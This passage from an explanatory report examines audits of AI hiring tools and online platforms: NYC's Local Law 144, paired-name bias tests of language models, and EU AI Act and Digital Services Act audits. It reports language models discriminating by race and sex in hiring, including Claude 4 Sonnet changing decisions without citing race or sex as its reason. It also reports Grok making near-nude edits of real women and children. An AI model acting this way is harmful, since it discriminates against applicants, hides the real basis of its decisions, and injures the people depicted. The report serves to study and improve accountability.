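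Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the law binds employers but the vendor usually runs the tool and holds the records. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked access. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the records.

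The records were sometimes poor as well. Some clients had not collected data on sex or ethnicity and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. One client had no data on gender, so it assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half male and half female. Auditors also said that the practice of guessing race or gender from names continued, even though the city forbids it. And because the city gave little guidance on sampling, one auditor said it would be "very easy" to pick rows of data that gave stellar results. (The auditor added that they would never do this.)

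The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor is. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared clients' data beforehand, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that someone else had carried out an audit properly. Some did more than one of these.

This variety makes independence hard to define. The law requires that the auditor have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it sets no professional qualifications. One auditor wanted to work closely with clients because better data practices made for a better audit. Two others thought that anyone who gives advice is no longer independent, so they did not call themselves auditors. They sold advice and preparation instead, which they found more lucrative. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on financial reporting, bans auditors from selling certain other services to the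 companies they audit. Some employers interpreted independence much more loosely and had one internal department audit a tool that another department used.

Advice from auditors can be useful, because reporting a number alone may change nothing. But an auditor who helps fix a tool and then tests it is partly assessing their own work. Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws define the roles separately, set standards for auditors and create a body to oversee them, as US law does for financial auditors.

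### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it relied mainly on complaints. It received very few, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public information line, about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law, according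 to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt).

The broken phone line probably only partly explains the lack of complaints. Applicants who never received a notice have no obvious way of knowing that software scored them, so they may not realize they have anything to complain about.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt list their subjects as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. (Both work at DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced the duplicate reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.)

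None of the 17 potential violations has been proved, and one company may account for several. Even so, a gap this large between two reviews of the same companies suggests that the department's check was superficial. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither. The sample was also favourable, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

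The department replied that it had limited resources, which is fair, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Null compliance undermines the second claim. Violations of this law leave little public evidence, so a department that waits for complaints should expect few whether or not employers obey.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department's review of the 32 companies shows that it can at least check public documents without waiting for a complaint.

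### What the city promised and did in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and staff training. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

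It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints helps little if applicants do not know they have grounds to complain.

The department gave this response before its current commissioner, Sam Levine, took over. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division that can handle data-heavy investigations. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

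In the autumn, Levine outlined an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 would be an obvious place to start, but most of the initiatives that WilmerHale highlights so far concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. The department is better equipped than it was in 2025, but extra staff and a strategy do not yet show that it checks hiring tools more thoroughly.

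### Who has to test under other states' laws

New York City requires the employer to commission a bias audit, even though the vendor usually has the data. Other states divide the work between employer and vendor differently, and several do not require audits.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. Employers must also give notice that they use AI, but the state has postponed the rules on how to give it. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to test their tools even where no law formally requires it. The incentive is almost the opposite of New York's, because an Illinois employer is liable for a biased result and so has a reason to find and fix the problem, but has no duty to publish anything.

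Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, is partly based on the New York law but does not require an audit. Employers must tell people what the tool is for, what data it uses and where the data comes from. If someone sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias.

The original version of Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers to document how they had evaluated a tool for discrimination and employers to assess its impact every year. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, to allow time for revisions.

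California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that make larger employers assess the risks of using software for significant decisions such as hiring. Duties specific to automated decisions, including notice to applicants, begin in January 2027. California officials are also paying more attention to bias in these tools, as PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July.

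Unlike New York's law, none of these four approaches combines an annual independent audit with compulsory publication. Colorado's original design comes closest to solving the auditors' data problem because it placed separate duties on the developer.

### Can publicity make hiring tools fairer?

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It relies on applicants seeing the results and avoiding employers with biased tools, which is supposed to lead employers and vendors to choose or build fairer ones. The threat of discrimination lawsuits is supposed to add pressure.

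This theory is weakest where it relies on applicants. The trained students knew what to look for, yet they clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found neither. Only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports, though the researchers had told them to include anything plausible. None of the 13 different reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

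Even a clear report would leave the applicant with a difficult choice. Employers do not have to offer a human review unless another law requires it, so avoiding the tool may mean giving up the chance at the job. If a human review is available, the applicant has no figures on how biased the reviewers are, and a tool with an impact ratio of 0.7 could still be the better option.

Pressure from customers looks more promising. Five of the first 19 audits the researchers found came from vendors, which the law does not require to publish anything. The vendors presumably hoped to reassure employers, and the law's supporters wanted them to compete in this way. But vendors that can choose what to publish will release good results and withhold bad ones, so employers cannot learn much about the tools they most need to avoid.

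The threat of lawsuits gives employers a reason to choose fair tools, but also a reason not to publish evidence of unfair ones. Burrows writes that the EEOC had begun to apply existing civil rights law to hiring technology while she was its chair. Now that the federal government is retreating from disparate-impact rules, employers have less to fear from publishing a low ratio and less reason to improve it, although private lawsuits remain possible.

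Supporters of the law can reply that it has never been fairly tested. An employer that expects neither a complaint nor an inspection has little reason to publish an audit, so the low publication numbers may reflect weak enforcement more than a flaw in the idea behind the law. This is plausible, because AI developers published most of their EU training-data summaries only around the time fines became possible, and a few well-publicised fines in New York could have a similar effect. The Comptroller's staff also found many more potential problems when they looked more closely at published audits.

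The law has had some useful effects even without much enforcement. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that it made clients document their tools and discuss how they used them. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring change through this kind of internal review, rather than through applicants' choices. Some employers also told Wright and colleagues that they had stopped using the tools in New York, although nobody knows whether the people who replaced the tools are less biased.

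Better enforcement could get more audits published. The department could start by asking a random sample of large employers which tools they use and how much weight they give them. The answers would show what share of these employers the law covers, which is needed to calculate a compliance rate, and how many had wrongly declared themselves exempt. A public collection of all the audits, which both studies recommend, would let journalists, lawyers and competing vendors make comparisons that applicants cannot.

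Even if the law were fully enforced, an employer could avoid it by giving the tool's score slightly less weight, or could publish a low impact ratio and keep using the tool. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the score. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they accept that any such number would be arbitrary and blunt.

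## Experiments that test language models for bias

An experiment can show whether a hiring tool reacts to applicants' sex or race or to something else in their applications, which even a complete and honest count of who passed the screening cannot show. In a paired test, the tester gives the tool two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the results. Social scientists have used this method on human employers for decades by sending them fictitious CVs. Researchers now use it on language models such as GPT and Claude, which can read a CV and rate the candidate without special training in hiring.

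### How a paired test works

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, as in the New York example. The auditor makes two versions of each of the 200 applications, one with a man's name and pronouns and one with a woman's, and runs all 400 through the tool. The table shows two possible results.

| Original applicants | Name on the application | Number advancing if the tool ignores sex | Number advancing if the tool favours men |
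|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | Man's | 50 | 50 |
| 100 men | Woman's | 50 | 40 |
| 100 women | Man's | 40 | 50 |
| 100 women | Woman's | 40 | 40 |

An ordinary outcome count covers only men with men's names and women with women's names, so it shows 50% of men and 40% of women advancing in both cases. The other two rows, in which the names are swapped, distinguish the cases. If the tool ignores sex, the men sent applications that it rates more highly. If it favours men, the two groups' applications are equally strong and a woman's name lowers the chance of advancing by ten percentage points.

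A tool with a perfect impact ratio can also be biased. If the women's applications were stronger but the tool marked them down, 45 of each group might advance.

A model usually gives both versions of an application the same answer, so the evidence of bias comes from the pairs where its answers differ. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job adverts. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model gave both the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, which means the model advanced White-named candidates at a rate 2.12 percentage points higher.

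If names had no systematic effect, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, with 698 each way and a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. (Each job advert supplied four pairs, which are not fully independent, but correcting for this did not change the conclusion.)

A typical outcome audit would miss a bias of this size. If a model advanced 50% of White-named applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black-named ones, the impact ratio would be 0.96.

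### Teaching applicants in Texas

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on the same applications. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They gave GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the CV and the interview transcript, and asked it to summarize the candidate and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

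They first calculated impact ratios, which varied with the score used as the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score more often than White applicants, though the estimates were imprecise. White applicants more often received at least a 4, and all three groups received at least a 3 at almost the same rate. Even a clear gap could have reflected differences in qualifications rather than bias.

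The researchers then made eight versions of each application, covering four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate them. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, although the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

Gaebler and colleagues checked whether the models had detected the change by prompting them to state each candidate's race and sex. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Without such a check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the model had not detected the change.

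For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules or gave it only the CV. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

### The same model, opposite results

One might hope that later studies would settle which way language models lean. They have not, even for GPT-3.5:

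- When it rated teaching applicants from 1 to 5, it favoured women and racial minorities, as Gaebler and colleagues found.
- When it decided with a single "yes" or "no" whether to offer a phone interview, it favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92, according to Gao and colleagues.
- In JobFair, a set of tests that *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes, it was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction.
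- When it estimated salaries, it gave men higher figures, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also gave it different tasks, applicants and instructions.

Gao and colleagues also tested 13 newer models, released from 2024 to 2026. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Because the researchers tested so many models, two of the nine results could be due to chance. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers suggest that post-training first pushed models from the biases in their training data to the opposite bias, and later towards neutrality.

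This is plausible, but it rests on a single model from 2023, and the Texas study found a preference for minority candidates in that same model. The researchers also did not examine how any of the models were trained, so their results show that a bias finding can go out of date when the developer replaces the model, but do not explain why.

Some of the conflict between studies arises because they ask models for different outputs. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public CVs and had five models evaluate them, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the difference averaged $899. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times more likely to hire the woman and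 considered her more qualified, but still recommended paying her less. An auditor who tested only one of these outputs would conclude that the models favour women or men, depending on whether the test covered hiring or pay.

### How wording and context change the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied whether language models that show little bias in a simple hiring test show more in a realistic one. (Marks works at Anthropic.) In every experiment, the researchers told the models not to discriminate. In a basic test, the gaps between groups were about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral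 Small, a model anyone can download, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's description when they had to answer "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but removing it made little difference.

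The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but it never mentioned race or sex as a reason.

The results of a bias test also depend on how it signals the user's race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. The researchers indicated race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal changed the answers. For the same group, the effects of different lists of names correlated at 0.99, but the effects of different kinds of signal correlated at only 0.66 on average. With the same kind of signal, the effects for Black and White users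 correlated at 0.98, so the kind of signal mattered more than the race it indicated. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

The cues that signal a candidate's group can also convey other information. In the salary experiment, Keita and colleagues deliberately described female candidates with words such as "understanding" and male ones with words such as "technical", because people often describe women and men differently. They separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns in an experiment with 300 CVs and four of the models. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of the four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. The masculine wording raised it in every case. Where the name,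 title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, which means that the wording caused much of the original result.

The study's racial comparisons are harder to interpret because the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time. When they failed to recognise a White version, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

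### What changing a name cannot reveal

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple algorithm to score students' risk of receiving grants improperly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that it used only a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents received higher scores. These seemingly neutral criteria put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. The algorithm scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

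A paired test that changed students' names would have found no bias, because the algorithm never used names. Auditors instead compared the scores with group statistics on students' origins from the national statistics office. This comparison required outcome data that a paired test does not need.

Language models can pick up indirect clues to a candidate's identity. When Karvonen and Marks added an affiliation with a historically Black college to anonymised CVs, some models favoured those candidates over candidates affiliated with a mostly White university. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) also cites evidence from nine models that the prose of a CV can reveal a candidate's identity even after the obvious details are removed. A vendor could therefore hide names from its model, pass a test that changes only names, and still have a biased tool. For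 this reason, Gaebler and colleagues call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact.

The two kinds of evidence also fit different legal claims. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) distinguishes disparate treatment, which involves intentional discrimination based on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact. A paired test bears most directly on disparate treatment because it shows that the characteristic itself changed the decision, though it cannot show that anyone intended this. A court considering disparate impact would still want to know what happened to real applicants.

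### What developers and employers cannot see

Suppose a developer finds that a woman's name lowers a candidate's score by one point on a 100-point scale. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, the only women who lose an interview because of the bias are those who would otherwise have scored exactly 70. That could be none of them or eight in 100. The developer cannot tell which, because it does not know the employer's cut-off or applicants. It also does not see the employer's prompt, which can create or remove a bias by itself.

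An employer that screens applicants with a language model knows who applied and what cut-off it set, but not how the developer trained the model, and a vendor often writes the prompt. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and laws on hiring tools that combine parts from several companies in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They describe a program that extracts information from CVs and shows no bias on its own, but contributes to discrimination once a vendor connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and filter. Each company might believe it complies with the law.

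An employer can test a finished hiring tool with matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, provided the vendor allows it. The employer doesn't need to know anything about the model's training to see whether a name changes the result in that use. Some researchers conclude that no single participant could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the companies cooperated, but this seems too pessimistic given what an employer can test. The test would not show which part of the system is responsible, however, and the employer would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model or the prompt.

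The tool is harder to repair from outside. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding and neutralising the patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to race and sex. This requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a closed model does not have. The employer can change the prompt, but that remedy failed in realistic settings. The developer could make the repair but may never learn that this employer needs it.

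A claim that a general-purpose model "is unbiased" is therefore of little use to an employer. The employer would need results for a specified model version, prompt, task, cut-off and group of applicants. The developer's tests could still help vendors avoid models with obvious problems.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined how Barcelona's public employment agency matched people with jobs. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst turns it into filters and keywords. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draws up a shortlist from which the employer chooses. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

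Women made up similar shares of registered candidates (51.5%) and of those hired (49.8%). But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.76. There was no significant gap in the lowest-paid jobs. A New York audit would not have to break results down by pay or working hours, so it could miss these gaps.

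The records also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded older people, or the data may be incomplete. A paired test of the search software would not have revealed this gap, because the tester invents the candidates.

The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. It had no data on candidates' qualifications, and 24% of the records did not include the candidate's gender. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, and the vendor did not disclose how its software matches and ranks people. The cause could be the candidates, the software, the analysts or some combination.

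The next step would be to use the broad audit to decide where to experiment. An auditor could add matched profiles to TalentClue and see which ones a search returns, then give analysts matched profiles and see whom they shortlist. If the gap appeared only in the second test, replacing the software would not fix it.

The gap in shortlisting also changed over time, falling from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved in the same period, from about 18% to 9%, but the gap fell faster, from roughly 36% of the overall rate to 14%. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring, which audit firms such as Eticas.ai could presumably sell.

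### Which laws require bias tests

The rules on hiring tools in New York, Illinois and Connecticut do not require paired tests, and neither does the EU's AI Act. China's standard for chatbots requires companies to question their models about discrimination, but assessors judge whether each answer is acceptable and do not compare answers about matched people.

In the United States, lawsuits may create more pressure to run such tests. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. But evidence can be difficult to get. Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 legal actions over algorithmic discrimination and found recurring problems, including limited access to information and missing data on protected groups.

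For high-risk systems such as recruitment software, the AI Act requires the company that puts the system on the market, often the vendor, to use training and test data that meets quality criteria. It must also have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. These duties are limited because they are part of the Act's rules on data, and a model trained on representative data can still be biased.

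A vendor that builds on someone else's model also lacks the developer's training data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. This applies even to general-purpose models that developers give away under an open-source licence. The requirement could give vendors some of the information and access they lack, though much will depend on what a small vendor can get a large developer to sign.

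The amended Act also lets companies use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. A paired test with invented applicants often does not need such data, but finding a problem like the Dutch one may require it. The amendments extended this permission to employers and to developers of models that are not high-risk, but state that it "does not create any obligation" for them to test.

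The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The European Union said it did so because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise companies were behind schedule. Systems already on the market by the new date do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch a screening tool in November 2027 and avoid the bias duties for as long as it does not change the design significantly, which gives it a reason to keep an old model even if a fairer one is available.

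## Audits of how platforms assess the harm they cause

The AI Act's duties for recruitment software will not apply until December 2027, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire independent auditors every year. These auditors examine how a company deals with harms ranging from illegal posts to damage to children's mental health.

### The yearly cycle

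The strictest rules apply to "very large" services, which reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. As Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains, the European Commission decides which services these are and enforces the rules against them. Each year, the company has to go through these steps:

1. It writes an assessment of the systemic risks its service creates (Article 34). Under the DSA, these are the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, to elections and public security, or to people's health and safety, including through gender-based violence. The company must also assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it.
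2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks (Article 35), such as checking users' ages or changing what its algorithm recommends.
3. It chooses and pays an independent auditor, who examines whether it complied with all its duties under the Act (Article 37).
4. If the auditor is not fully satisfied, the auditor recommends changes. The company has a month to adopt a written reply, and has to justify any recommendation it rejects.
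5. It publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit (Article 42). It may remove confidential information.

The public therefore learns about the risks late. X, the social network, published an assessment in November 2025 that described its service as of June. Requesting a report before it is published doesn't seem to help. The European Ombudsman (2026) recommended that the Commission consider releasing a risk report by X, but the Commission did not follow the recommendation, arguing that it could presume such reports to be confidential.

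### What auditors promise

DSA auditors have to reach "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. (Under the weaker standard of "limited assurance", an auditor reports only that nothing they saw suggested a problem.)

Suppose a platform has to tell people promptly what it decided about a post they reported. An auditor can sample 200 decisions and check how long each person waited, which is called substantive testing, or instead check that the company has a reliable procedure for sending the messages, which is called control-based testing. Either way, the auditor knows roughly what counts as compliance.

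Auditors cannot easily judge whether a company has identified its systemic risks properly, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. In practice, the company helps to set the standard. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), from the accounting firm BDO's audit of X, makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and "developing benchmarks, as needed", and warns that different acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results.

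For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion has to explain why.

### Who audited whom, and what they concluded

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits, which companies published in late 2024. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, while KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms.

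The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is comparing its own work with its competitors', but the underlying reports are public.

| Result | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
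| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look far worse than the conclusions on single duties because failing one duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a service had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would avoid a negative overall opinion only about 5% of the time. A reader can therefore learn very little from an overall "negative". Stripchat, a pornography site, received the fully positive opinion.

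The most common failure in the second round was not promptly telling people who reported content what the platform had decided and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this point in 43% of the reports.

Auditors were more lenient about risk assessment. On the duty to assess systemic risks, 32% of the second-round conclusions were positive, 45% were positive with comments and 5% were negative. Auditors declined to reach a judgment in the other 18%. For the duty to keep the documents behind those assessments, which is much easier to check, 87% of services received a positive conclusion.

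KPMG describes the results as steadily improving, but some of the improvement may come from the auditors. The percentages for single duties leave out those that auditors declined to judge, so an auditor who withholds a negative conclusion makes the average look better. Auditors may also apply the rules differently from year to year. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions in the first round to having the highest share of any service in the second, apparently with the same auditor. (KPMG's method may exaggerate this, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the Act and KPMG counted each verdict once for every duty in the article.)

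### What auditors declined to judge

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audits. In four of them, covering AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties because the Commission was already investigating the company. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases. It reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

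FTI did not follow this advice when it audited X. Although the Commission was investigating X, FTI gave the only negative conclusions on risk management in the first round. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks, although the Act names all of these. X told FTI that it had assessed the data risks separately, but did not provide the document.

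X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the rules, and then hired BDO for the second round of audits. BDO declined to judge ten duties that the Commission was investigating, including the main ones on risk. It reached no negative conclusions on the rest, but still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the ten it had not judged. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

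For 14 of X's duties, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures, not whether they worked, because X reported that the occasion for these duties never arose during the ten months of the audit. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that no such case arose on a network with tens of millions of European users.

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late November 2026, and some are still missing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a disagreement between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to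 introduce the checks.

### Fake nude images on X

X includes Grok, a chatbot that can generate and edit images. One obvious harm from this is sexual images of real people made without their consent.

In its August 2025 risk assessment, X (2025) first estimated how likely and how severe each harm was, which gave the "inherent" risk. It then rated its existing safeguards and multiplied the two scores to get the "residual" risk. X rated the inherent risk to public security as high and to elections as medium. It gave its safeguards the same rating for both, and the residual risk came out as medium in each case. Readers can't easily check such ratings because the published version omits many of the figures behind them.

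X assesses threats to private life together with gender-based violence. Its main new measure against intimate images was a connection to StopNCII.org, which lets victims create a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating platforms can detect copies. This is useful when a former partner reposts old photographs, but much less so when an AI tool generates new images, because no fingerprints of them exist yet.

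X also wrote that its rules apply to AI-generated content whatever its source. Those rules let moderators remove a fake image after someone posts it, but they do not stop a chatbot from making the image. X described safety checks for new features before launch and a process for assessing features likely to have a critical impact. BDO could have tested whether that process worked, but the process was part of the risk duties that BDO declined to judge.

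From late December 2025, users had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly naked, and Grok posted the results on X. BDO's audit covered the period up to June, so no auditor could have tested Grok's December behaviour as part of it. But if X's process for assessing new features was unreliable, an auditor could have warned about that.

In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly treated the risk as coming from images made elsewhere. X had a legal reason to be cautious, because the Commission was investigating it over Grok's images and could use any failings X published as evidence against it.

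### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first chatbot on the list. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so it has not yet had to publish a risk assessment or an audit under them. The first platforms' extra duties began in August 2023, and their audits appeared 15 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around April 2028.

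It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's web search, who are only part of its audience. Many conversations never involve a search. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate search from chat, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

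Some of the most worrying reports about chatbots concern long private conversations rather than search results. If the assessment covered only search, it might examine whether ChatGPT cites reliable news sites before an election but not how it responds to a suicidal teenager.

Designation will also let approved outside researchers request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and it will require OpenAI to publish an archive of the advertisements it shows. OpenAI will not choose or pay these researchers, so they are a useful check on its auditor.

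### How the audits compare with the Commission's fines

The Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by July 2026. In all three cases, auditors had left gaps on the matters behind the fines, so the fines cannot be used to test whether auditors miss problems when they give a company a clean audit.

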